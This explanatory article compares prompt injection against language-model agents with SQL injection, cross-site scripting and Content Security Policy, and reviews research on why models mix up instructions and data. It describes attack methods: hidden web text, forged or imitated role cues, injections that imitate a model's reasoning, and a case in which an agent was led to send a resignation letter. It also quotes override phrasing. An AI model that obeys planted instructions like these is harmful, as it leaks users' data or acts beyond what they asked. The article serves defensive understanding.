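# Prompt injection and the missing equivalent of Content Security Policy

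## What prompt injection is, and the older attacks it resembles

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted party causes a language model to act on that party's instructions. It threatens any software that gives a model instructions along with outside material, such as a web page, an email or a job application. If a sentence in the material also looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Databases and web browsers have had related faults for decades, and engineers have built remedies. One is Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of rules a website sends to the browser, which then refuses to load or run anything the rules do not allow. Software built on language models has no agreed equivalent of CSP.

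### Models, context windows and agents

A language model takes in text and computes which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It builds an answer by adding a token to the end of the text and repeating the computation. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can draw only on a single sequence of tokens called the context window. This sequence usually opens with the developer's standing directions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request and any material the request involves. Developers put markers between these parts, but as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the parts share a single memory, whereas a conventional program receives different kinds of input through separate channels.

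An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending mail or clicking in a browser. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary code around the model carries out the call. The result is added to the context window as more text, and the model computes its next step from the longer sequence. Wang and colleagues classify the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted, because nobody fully controls the environment the tools reach into. The model's next tool call depends on both the trusted and the untrusted text.

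### A meeting, and some invoices

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to read the morning's messages and move Thursday's meeting to a time that suits everyone. The assistant can search the mailbox, read messages, edit the calendar and send mail. It needs all of these abilities because the other attendees' preferences are in their replies and it has to tell them the new time. One message, from a stranger, contains a remark about the meeting followed by an instruction to forward the user's recent invoices to the stranger's address.

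When the assistant opens that message, the sentence enters the context window as the result of a tool call. The model may treat it as part of what the stranger wrote and go on to the calendar. Or it may follow it as an instruction, search for invoices and forward them. In the second case, no part of the mail system has malfunctioned. The user gave the assistant permission to read and send mail, and the forwarded email looks like any other message sent from the account.

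Telling the assistant to ignore every request it finds in a message would make it ignore requests the user wants it to act on, such as a colleague's "could we make it Tuesday?" Wang and colleagues use the term "context-dependent tasks" for jobs that require acting on such requests, and they found that most defences and benchmarks overlook these tasks.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

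The stranger's message is an indirect prompt injection because it reaches the model through content the model reads while working. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as when a visitor to a shop's chatbot tells it to ignore the shop's instructions and print them out. Google (2025) makes the same distinction and lists emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers of indirect injections. A direct attacker needs access to the application and mostly harms whoever built it, whereas an indirect attacker only has to place text where somebody else's assistant will find it. The victim of an indirect attack is a user who did nothing unusual and may never see the text.

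Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although people often use the names interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's safety training to obtain something it was trained to refuse. Under Willison's definitions, prompt injection needs an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to somebody else's untrusted text. The border between jailbreaking and direct injection is blurry, since in both a user types hostile text into a box. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), for example, describes a direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. The distinction matters a lot for indirect injection, though. A model that refused every harmful request could still forward the invoices, because forwarding invoices is harmless when the right person asks.

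### How the attack got its name

The attack is a little older than the term. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a taunt instead, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the request that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and got the same result. A day after the first examples appeared, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a post he continued to update. On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts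 about remote work, and members of the public soon got it to threaten the president.

All of these were direct injections. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) published the first study of indirect injection in deployed applications, *Not what you've signed up for*. They mainly targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page, hidden from the user, were enough to change what the assistant did. They also attacked code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4. They compared a model's processing of material retrieved from outside to running arbitrary code.

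The study's evidence is qualitative. It demonstrated that attacks could succeed but did not measure how often they would. Its lasting contribution was to identify what might go wrong, including data theft, fraud, manipulated summaries and denial of service. Greshake and colleagues noted that an attacker might only need to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. They also described how a mail assistant that reads messages, has access to personal data and sends replies could give the data away with no human involved, as in the invoice case. It could also copy the hostile text into the mail it sends, spreading the injection from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm.

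### SQL injection, and the two lines that end it

SQL is the language in which programs address databases. A shop's website might look up a customer's invoices by building a query around whatever name the visitor types into a form:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The program glues the shop's instruction and the visitor's data into one string, and the database has only the quotation marks to tell it where the name starts and stops. A visitor who types a quotation mark closes the name early. The database then interprets whatever comes next as more SQL, which could be a command to delete the table. A parameterised query prevents this:

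```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?"
db.execute(query, [name])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The program passes the name separately, and the database software guarantees that the name is used only as that value. If a visitor types a command to delete the table, the database searches for invoices under that name and finds none. The guarantee holds for every possible input, so the programmer does not have to recognise an attack to be safe from it.

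Websites were slow to adopt the remedy for SQL injection. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the attack back nearly 30 years and puts its peak around 2010, when a great many websites used SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attack rare. David C fears that language models are on the same path.

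In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent of SQL's question mark placeholder, which would let developers call GPT-3 with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another. A reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current architecture of language models. David C explains that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Separate parameters therefore achieve little if the model then processes their contents together.

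### Cross-site scripting and the confused deputy

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets their code to run in a victim's browser with the authority of a trusted site. This is possible because web pages can carry text and code in the same file. If a forum displays its members' comments without neutralising any code in them, a member can post a comment containing code, and the forum will send it to every reader as part of the page. The reader's browser then treats the code as the forum's own. If the reader is logged in, the code can do much of what the reader could do there.

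*AI Injection Attacks* (Lawrence, 2025) traces XSS to the same design choice as an older attack, the buffer overflow: mixing code with data. In a buffer overflow, an attacker overfills a region of memory meant for data, and the processor runs the excess as code. Most computers keep programs and data in one memory because it is convenient. Later processors added a feature that distinguishes the two more clearly, and browsers also got their protections, including CSP, after the fact. Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, does not know whether a language model could store instructions and data separately, but notes that the common design does not.

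These remedies have two different aims, separation and containment. A parameterised query provides separation by preventing untrusted data from acting as an instruction. CSP mostly provides containment by limiting what hostile code can do if it reaches the page anyway. For the mail assistant, separation would prevent the stranger's sentence from triggering a tool call. Containment would keep the invoices where they are even if the sentence did trigger one.

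The assistant is also what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The stranger, who cannot open the user's mailbox, gets the assistant to do it. David C prefers this comparison to the one with SQL injection, but notes that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". An ordinary deputy can check who is asking before it acts, but the assistant's context window holds the user's request and the stranger's in one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which is whose. David C therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The warning that the problem "may never be" fully remedied is David C's judgement about current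 models.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

For three years after the study of Bing Chat, most of the evidence came from researchers testing whether their own attacks worked. Measurements of other people's attacks followed in 2026. In the most detailed, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After excluding tutorials, news stories and other pages that merely discuss the subject, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

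What they counted was any text that functions as an instruction to an automated model, whatever its purpose. The purposes turn out to be a mixed bag:

| Aim of the injected text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
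| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract hidden prompts or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have several aims, so the rows overlap. Site operators placed about four fifths of the injections found in Common Crawl on their own sites, usually to target programs collecting their content. Many of them would call this self-defence. Data theft, the stranger's aim in the mail example, is in the row with the fewest injections. Forty-eight injections promoted a job candidate to automated screening systems. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human readers, typically because they were in parts of a web response that browsers do not display, or in text the same colour as its background.

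Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 of them, presented each page in four formats to 13 models, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed the injections most often, in 8% of runs. Formats that preserved the page's structure produced lower rates, partly because the structure showed that the text was hidden, and partly because long pages overflowed some models' context windows and produced no usable answer. In six runs the model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The attacks were crude and the task involved no tools, so these low rates are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve against an agent. An attacker who can mail the same text to thousands of people also doesn't need a high rate.

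Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each holding two to three billion pages, using phrase matching, then a language model to judge intent, then human review. It found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a few injections meant to steal data or delete a user's files. Most looked like the work of individuals experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying count, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Both scans began from known phrases, which catches clumsy attacks more readily than careful ones. More purposeful attacks do exist. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency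 payments.

All of this evidence comes from the public web, and it measures how much text was planted, not how many victims there were. Mail is private, so only the companies that carry it can look for messages like the stranger's on a large scale. Google is one of those companies, and *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes an evolving threat to users of its office and mail software, rather than a problem that can be solved once.

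## What Content Security Policy does, and how well it has worked

A browser may have a bank, a forum and a stranger's website open at the same time, and each can run code. The browser keeps them apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the scheme, host and port that web content comes from, so `https://forum.example` and `https://bank.example` are different origins. De Ryck, who trains developers in web security, explains in *An Updated Security Model of the Web* that content can interact freely with other content from the same origin, but the browser restricts its interactions with content from other origins. Code on the stranger's website therefore can't read the user's bank balance, even if the bank's page is open in the next tab.

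Cross-site scripting gets around this rule because the attacker's code arrives inside the trusted page. A hostile comment on the forum is part of a document from `forum.example`, so the browser gives it the forum's origin. The same-origin policy then works as designed and gives the attacker's code the same access as the forum's own code. To prevent this, the browser would have to distinguish code that the forum's developers meant to send from code that ended up in the page some other way. Content Security Policy lets the developers tell the browser which code they meant to send.

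### How a browser applies a policy

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of Content Security Policy (CSP) to a 2007 proposal for browsers to restrict scripts according to a policy supplied by the website. The first paper on CSP followed in 2010, and Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, shipped experimental versions in 2011. The current text is *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards.

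A website normally sends its policy in a response header, a line of metadata that arrives ahead of the page. The forum's might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com; report-to csp-reports
```

Semicolons separate the directives, each of which controls one kind of behaviour. The source list in `script-src` gives the places scripts may come from, which here are the forum's own origin, written `'self'`, and one outside host that supplies shared code. The `default-src` directive covers content types that have no directive of their own, and `report-to` specifies where the browser should send violation reports.

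Suppose the page first tries to load a script from `https://cdn.example.com/menu.js`. Because this is a script, the browser checks the address against the `script-src` list before sending the request. The host is on the list, so the browser fetches the script and runs it with the forum's authority, even though it came from another host. This is why the choice of hosts on the list matters so much.

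Further down, the browser reaches the hostile comment, which contains an inline script, one written directly into the page. An inline script has no address to compare. A policy that restricts scripts blocks inline ones unless it makes an exception, and the forum's makes none, so the browser doesn't run the script and reports the violation to the forum. It would do the same to an inline script written by the forum's own developers, who have to move such code into separate files before they can use this policy.

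Another comment contains an image from `https://pics.example.net`. The policy has no directive for images, so the browser falls back on `default-src`, which allows only the forum's own origin, and never sends the request. Blocking the image matters because its address can contain data, which the request would deliver to whoever runs the host. W3C warns that a policy protects against such leaks only as well as its loosest directive. For example, a policy that blocks everything except images, but allows images from any host, still allows data to be sent to any host.

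An attacker can't relax the policy by writing another one into the comment. When a page has several policies, the browser enforces all of them, so an extra policy can only add restrictions.

### Nonces, hashes and Trusted Types

Source lists can also identify individual scripts. One way is a nonce, a random value that the server generates afresh for every response. The server puts the value in the policy and attaches it to each script it means to send:

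```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-ch4hvvbHDpv7'

<script nonce="ch4hvvbHDpv7" src="/menu.js"></script>
```

The browser runs only scripts with the matching value. Somebody who posted a comment yesterday can't know today's nonce, so a script in the comment will not run. The nonce in the example is shortened for readability. W3C recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, because anyone who can guess the nonce can bypass the policy.

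A hash is a fingerprint computed from a script's exact text. If the policy lists the hash, the browser runs a script with that text and no other, which suits pages that rarely change. But W3C points out that a hash doesn't ensure the code runs as the developer intended. For example, if a site has approved a short script that transfers money when the user clicks a button, an attacker may be able to inject that script elsewhere on the page.

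Scripts often load further scripts. This makes nonces harder to use because an outside library doesn't have the page's nonce to attach to them. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` solves this by extending trust to scripts that a trusted script adds in certain ways. It also makes the browser ignore the list of approved hosts. An attacker who can influence the address from which a trusted script loads another script can then bring in any code.

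Another keyword, `'unsafe-inline'`, permits every inline script, including one an attacker posts in a comment. It lets a site adopt CSP without rewriting old pages, but removes most of the protection. Browsers that support nonces ignore the keyword when the policy also contains a nonce, and many sites keep it only for older browsers. A count of policies containing `'unsafe-inline'` will therefore include some strong ones.

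Developers who are unsure what a policy would break can send it in report-only mode, in which the browser reports everything the policy would have blocked but doesn't block it. They can correct the policy as reports arrive and enforce it later.

CSP's script controls leave a gap when a site's own approved script mishandles untrusted text, for example by passing a search term from the page's address to a browser function that turns text into page content or code. Security engineers call the resulting attack DOM-based XSS, after the browser's internal model of the page. Kotowicz (2021), in the Google progress report *Trusted Types*, counts around 60 functions that can cause it and considers CSP's script controls poorly suited to stopping it, because the site's owner often intended the data to flow that way. Trusted Types is a browser mechanism, switched on through the CSP header, that makes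 these functions refuse ordinary text and accept only special objects. The site creates these objects in a few designated pieces of code that are supposed to make the text safe first. Trusted Types is closer to separation than to containment, since it acts before the text can become code.

### A second line of defence

In the forum example, the policy mattered only because the forum had failed to escape the comment. Escaping replaces the characters that mark code with harmless equivalents, so that the browser displays the comment as text. Many template systems, the software that assembles web pages, now do this automatically and adjust the method to where the text will appear in the page. Automatic escaping is the web's nearest counterpart to the parameterised query, because it keeps data from becoming code.

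The browser consults CSP after it has already read part of the comment as a script, and the policy determines only whether that script has any effect. W3C states that CSP is "not intended as a first line of defense" against injection and doesn't replace validating and escaping input. Weichselbaum and Ross (2016), who introduced Google's early work on strict policies, likewise present CSP as a backup for the bugs that they argue will inevitably slip past automatic escaping and security scanners in complex applications.

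Nonces bring CSP a little closer to a parameterised query, because the server uses them to mark its own code, but they don't give the same guarantee. If a developer inserts untrusted text into a script that has a valid nonce, the browser will run the whole script, including any code an attacker put in that text.

The protection is also uneven. Weichselbaum and colleagues found the benefit "overwhelmingly concentrated" in the directives that stop scripts from running. If a hostile script does run, it can work around most of the other directives. Even when a policy blocks the script, the attacker may still be able to restyle the page to mislead the reader, or redirect a form to send its contents elsewhere.

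### What makes such a policy possible

Several things had to be true of the web before a short header could contain an attack. The forum example relies on five properties:

1. Content carries provenance that the browser can check. Provenance is a record of who created a piece of content and how it reached the system. For a script it might be the host that served it, a nonce that only the server could have attached, or a hash of its text. None of these requires the browser to understand what the script does.

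2. Dangerous effects pass through a few typed operations. A page can't send data or run code in some unspecified way. It has to load a script, request an image, submit a form or open a connection, and the browser knows which of these is happening. Each operation is an enforcement point, where the browser can check an action against the policy before it takes effect. The 60 functions behind DOM-based XSS show what happens when dangerous operations multiply.

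3. The check is deterministic. The browser compares addresses, nonces and hashes by fixed rules in ordinary code. An attacker can't talk it into an exception, and a thousand rewordings of a hostile script without the nonce will fail like the first.

4. Somebody who knows the application writes the policy. The browser's maker can't know which outside host supplies the forum's menu, but the forum's developers can. As Franken, Van Goethem and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Analyzing the Lifecycle and Mitigation Process of Content Security Policy Bugs*, the website defines the policy and the browser enforces it. The reader, who is the one at risk, doesn't have to make any decisions.

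5. All major browsers share one format. A developer writes the policy once, without asking which browser each reader uses. Support has often been uneven, and browsers have had bugs of their own in enforcing CSP, which are the subject of Franken and colleagues' study. But the format allows for differences: a single header can include `'strict-dynamic'` for newer browsers and a list of hosts for older ones.

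The properties concern what a browser can enforce, but the quality of a site's policy depends on its developers, and for most of CSP's history the results have been poor.

### Why most early policies failed

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses for CSP headers. Around 1.7 million hosts had one, but a million of those hosts belonged to five e-commerce applications that reused a few policies. The researchers therefore counted identical policies once, which left 26,011. Their automated checks found that 94.72% of these policies would not stop an attacker who had already found an injection flaw on the site from running a script.

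At 94.72% of the sites, the policy would not have stopped an attack that got past the first line of defence, but that doesn't mean the sites were open to attack. Among the 22,425 policies that were enforced and meant to stop scripts, the share that could be bypassed was almost the same, at 94.68%.

Much of the failure was obvious from the policies, since 87.63% of that group allowed all inline scripts and had no nonce to override the permission. But the researchers could bypass even 51.05% of the 2,437 policies that avoided `'unsafe-inline'` and similarly glaring permissions, mostly because of the hosts the policies allowed.

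When a site approves a host because it needs one script from it, it approves every script on that host. Some hosts offered a data service that returned its answer as a script and let the requester choose part of that script's text. Others stored a copy of AngularJS, a popular library that reads parts of a page as templates and runs the expressions in them. Neither feature is a flaw in itself, so the hosts' operators had no reason to remove it. But an attacker whose own code is blocked can make the page load one of these approved scripts and use it to carry out the attack, which makes the script a confused deputy. The browser correctly verified where the script came from, but this turned out to be a poor guide to whether the script was safe.

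Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often in script lists, 14 offered such a bypass, though two of them did so only in combination with another permissive setting. Policies with longer lists were more likely to be bypassable. The median policy approved 12 hosts, and at that length the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies. They consider their figures a lower bound because they searched only for bypasses that a program could find.

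They concluded that developers should stop listing hosts and use nonces, which were already part of the standard, and they proposed `'strict-dynamic'` to make nonces practical on sites with many scripts. They had tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. The policy they gave it in February 2015 was based on approved addresses. It needed five major revisions that year, grew to 15 long addresses, and still included at least one that an attacker could exploit. After they switched to nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`, the policy was shorter and had needed no further changes.

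### The burden of keeping a list

Even a list with no unsafe hosts can become unsafe without anybody editing it. In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 373 sites that approved specific domains for scripts, 50 approved at least one that an attacker might have been able to exploit. Fifteen sites trusted domains whose registration had expired or never existed, so that anyone could have bought them. Eleven had apparently mistyped a name, and each typing mistake stayed in force for every visitor until someone noticed it. One, on the website of the credit agency Experian, lasted seven months. Another 26 sites trusted domains that pointed to a private network address, which would let an attacker on the visitor's own local network supply the script. (Some sites had more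 than one of these problems.)

The same archive shows how much work a policy took. Airbnb started testing one in report-only mode in November 2014. It enforced a version in May 2015, switched it off for two weeks, and then spent two and a half years updating hashes in a policy that allowed scripts from any encrypted address. It settled on an enforced list of 33 sites in March 2018. Roth and colleagues found that only 130 (29%) of the 449 sites that had tried out restrictions on content in report-only mode went on to enforce such restrictions. Another 79 sites abandoned CSP after using it for at least a year.

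These are failures of the fourth property. Developers know their application better than the browser's maker does, but they may not know everything it loads, because a modern website includes advertising, analytics and other outside code that changes without notice. Of those 449 trials, the ones that ended in report-only mode at least avoided breaking a live site.

### Adoption today

CSP has since become fairly common. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 annual web survey reports adoption of 21.9%, up from 18.5% the year before. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives a similar figure. Scott Helme, Report URI's founder, crawls the million most popular sites every day. On 13 June 2026 he found a policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 sites that responded, compared with roughly 1,400 in 2016. Report URI sells CSP reporting services, so it benefits when more sites adopt CSP and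 when people believe existing policies need attention.

| | HTTP Archive, 2025 | Report URI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a policy | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Policies with `'unsafe-inline'` | 92% | 46.8% |
| Policies with a nonce | about 20% | 24.7% |
| Policies with `'strict-dynamic'` | about 10% | 1.6% |

The two sources agree on the number of policies but not on their contents, at least partly because HTTP Archive calculates its keyword percentages from policies that set `script-src`, whereas Report URI uses all policies. Many policies don't control scripts at all. According to HTTP Archive, sites most often use CSP to make the browser use encrypted connections and to stop other sites from embedding their pages. Both uses are helpful and much easier to set up than script controls.

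Some of the policies counted in either figure for `'unsafe-inline'` may still block injected scripts, because browsers that support nonces ignore the keyword when the policy also has a nonce. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* gives the example of Google's Cloud Console, whose header contains both. However, about three quarters of the policies in the 2026 crawl have no nonce, and hashes were rare in earlier surveys. Many sites have adopted CSP, but far fewer use it in a way that protects against injected scripts. Report URI attributes this gap to a lack of information about which scripts a site runs. The company sells that information, but its explanation fits the history that Roth and colleagues documented.

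### Strict policies at Google

Google has published the best evidence that a well-written policy works. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo (2019), in the conference talk *CSP*, examined the XSS flaws that outside researchers had reported to the company in 2018. On Google's most sensitive domains, nine of these flaws were on pages with a strict (nonce-based) policy, which prevented exploitation of seven. Across all sensitive domains, it stopped 12 of 20. CSP is meant for flaws like these, which had got past Google's other defences.

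The numbers are small and come from the engineers who promoted the policy. They may also understate CSP's effect, because a researcher who finds a flaw but can't exploit it has less reason to report it. Google's *A Recipe for Scaling Security* asks researchers to report such flaws even if "CSP is spoiling your fun". In a later and larger count, Google (2020) credited CSP with mitigating more than 30 high-risk XSS flaws in two years. By then, strict policies covered 75% of Google's outgoing traffic. Google did not say how many flaws the policies had failed to stop.

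The longer trend is more impressive but harder to attribute to CSP. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that critical web vulnerabilities such as XSS have fallen by more than an order of magnitude, while the number of applications grew. Hundreds of applications built on Google's most secure frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. Strict CSP is one of 11 protections against injection in those frameworks, alongside automatic escaping, Trusted Types and checks that reject unsafe code before it can run. To do harm with a comment like the one on the forum, an attacker would have to defeat the rules for building responses, the template system and the policy, one after another.

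Report URI credits CSP with the fall in XSS from 30% of Google's payments to outside researchers in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. It argues that CSP deserves the credit for Trusted Types because Trusted Types is delivered through CSP. This confuses the CSP header with the protection it switches on. Kotowicz reported no DOM-based XSS in the 130 Google services that had adopted Trusted Types by mid-2021, and those services had largely stopped untrusted text from reaching dangerous functions. Most of the long-term fall could be due to better separation of untrusted text from code, with CSP blocking some of what remained. The 2018 figures that count individual flaws stopped only by CSP are better evidence for the policy itself.

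Google could also put in more work than most sites can. It first introduced strict CSP on some critical services, then made it the default for new ones, so their developers don't have to write a policy. Many existing services still had none, and the security team filed about 800 requests for changes with their owners. The team roughly estimates that these took at least four years of engineering time, not counting its own. By the end of 2023, 96% of Google's most sensitive services enforced CSP.

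## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

A browser can enforce Content Security Policy because it can check which host a script came from, or whether the script has the right nonce, before running it. The program that runs an email assistant can also identify the source of each text at first, since it holds the developer's instructions, receives the user's request and fetches each email through a tool. But it then joins all three into a single sequence of tokens, and after that only training leads the model to treat them differently.

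### How three texts become one sequence

In a typical system, the inputs of the assistant that has to move Thursday's meeting go through five steps:

1. The program stores each text as a message with a role. A message format documented by OpenAI has five: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The stranger's email gets the tool role because a tool fetched it.

2. A template joins the messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, explains that the template turns the list of messages into one sequence, often adding control tokens to show where each message starts and whose it is. The sequence now runs from a marker for the developer's directions, through the directions themselves, the user's marker and request, and the tool's marker and email, to a marker that invites the assistant to write.

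3. A tokeniser replaces every token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The markers get numbers too, just as words do.

4. The model looks up each number in a table and retrieves a vector, a long list of values that represents the token. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, stress that one table serves trusted and untrusted text alike. The word "forward" has the same vector in the user's request as in the stranger's email. With three different tokenisers, they found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in ordinary user messages.

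5. The vectors pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones.

The model chooses its next token from the vector at the end of the sequence. In each layer, the sum that reaches this position has two parts:

```
update = sum of (weight × content) over trusted tokens
       + sum of (weight × content) over untrusted tokens
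```

Training could teach the model to give very little weight to an instruction in a stranger's email when it chooses a tool call. But the model must give its text some weight, or it couldn't read the email.

A database parses a parameterised query while the placeholder is still empty. This fixes the operation, such as finding the invoices whose customer equals some value, so the value supplied afterwards cannot change it. A language model has no parsing stage that fixes what it will do before it reads an email. Every token it produces, including the name of a tool, can depend on everything in the sequence.

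### Role markers are learned cues

Before chat training, a model continues whatever text it gets, and Hugging Face points out that a chat-trained model still works by continuing a sequence. Training adds tendencies, such as answering text that follows the user's marker and treating text after the tool's marker as material. OpenAI ranks its roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom. This ranking describes how the model should behave, but no separate mechanism enforces it. The roles haven't always been clear-cut either, since OpenAI (2024) described the user role as holding input from end users, or as "a catch-all for data" that a developer wanted to give the model.

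Pant and colleagues argue that an attacker can forge the markers by typing them into the untrusted text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) say in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that software now inserts the markers and users no longer control them. Their experiments suggest that attackers may not need to forge markers, because models infer who is speaking largely from other cues.

Researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles in turn, such as user and tool. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the role. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. But when the researchers put real users' messages inside tool markers, the probe still gave them an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the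 model. The probability that they were tool text never exceeded 20%. The style of the messages had shifted the activations in the same direction as a user marker would have, and by more than the tool marker shifted them back.

The probe's readings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages, varied the text around it, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent. The command succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest readings for user text, and in 70% in the group with the highest. One cue that raised the reading was a plain statement that the text came from the user.

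A probe of this kind doesn't rule out that the model also stores the true marker somewhere else. The researchers probed four open models of moderate size, so larger ones may differ. But storing the true marker doesn't protect the user unless the model acts on it.

Earlier experiments had found other cues that models use in place of the markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained a small Llama model to carry out the system message and treat the user message as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed, because it had learned to identify instructions by the type of task, such as checking grammar. It also treated text near the start of the sequence as more authoritative. In one test, putting a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" ahead of the real instruction cut the instruction's success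 rate from 100% to below 50%. Shifting only the tokens' position numbers also weakened the instruction, so the wording of the extra sentence wasn't the whole cause.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

The argument in David C's post of December 2025 rests on three premises:

1. The systems that engineers have managed to protect from injection, such as databases, process instructions and data in different ways, and the remedies enforce this difference. David C gives the example of a feature of ARM processors that tags memory according to its purpose.

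2. A language model, which only predicts the next token, has no such difference to enforce.

3. Current defences try to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it. They include detecting injections, training models to put instructions first, and marking which text is data.

David C concludes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The premises explain why nobody can offer the kind of guarantee that comes with a parameterised query, but they are not evidence of how often attacks will succeed.

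Two weeks later, OpenAI, which sells such systems, said much the same in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It describes an attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker found against an agent that operates the user's browser. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", but it expects to make attacks harder and more costly and to reduce the real-world risk materially.

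OpenAI reasons differently from David C, comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering. People have no token stream and can usually tell their own intentions from a stranger's email, yet they still fall for scams. If the comparison holds, a model could still be deceived even if it kept perfect track of where its input came from.

### Would a different model solve it?

David C's argument is about current models, and other designs are possible. Processors gained their barrier between code and data late. Pant and colleagues date the marking of memory as non-executable to the early 2000s. Attackers got around this barrier by reusing code already in memory, but the barrier and other defences together made attacks much harder. At least some of the differences David C calls inherent are therefore later additions.

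Researchers have begun to try something similar with language models. One design, *ASIDE* (2025), gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors from the first layer on, so an attacker can't change a token's type by rewording the text. Pant and colleagues seem too generous in considering this the kind of separation that is needed. A processor can block the execution of anything in non-executable memory, but a model has no separate "obey" operation to block. The different vectors mark which text is data, but the model still has to learn what to do with that information. *ASIDE* measures how well it learns this, using a score described below.

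Learned separation without a guarantee may not be good enough in practice, though newer models ignore many simple attacks. In an agent test by Ye and colleagues, a hidden command to send out a secret file succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. The low rates seem to have come more from familiarity with a type of attack than from distinguishing the source of the command.

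Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a GPT-3.5 model that they had trained to resist injections. They added an instruction to ignore the rules to either the user message or the system message. The trained model refused the request that followed in 99.8% of cases when the instruction was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The untrained model refused in 100% and 74% of cases, so its refusals depended more on where the instruction came from. A test with hostile text only in the user message would have made the trained model look nearly perfect and would not have detected that it had lost much of this sensitivity to the source.

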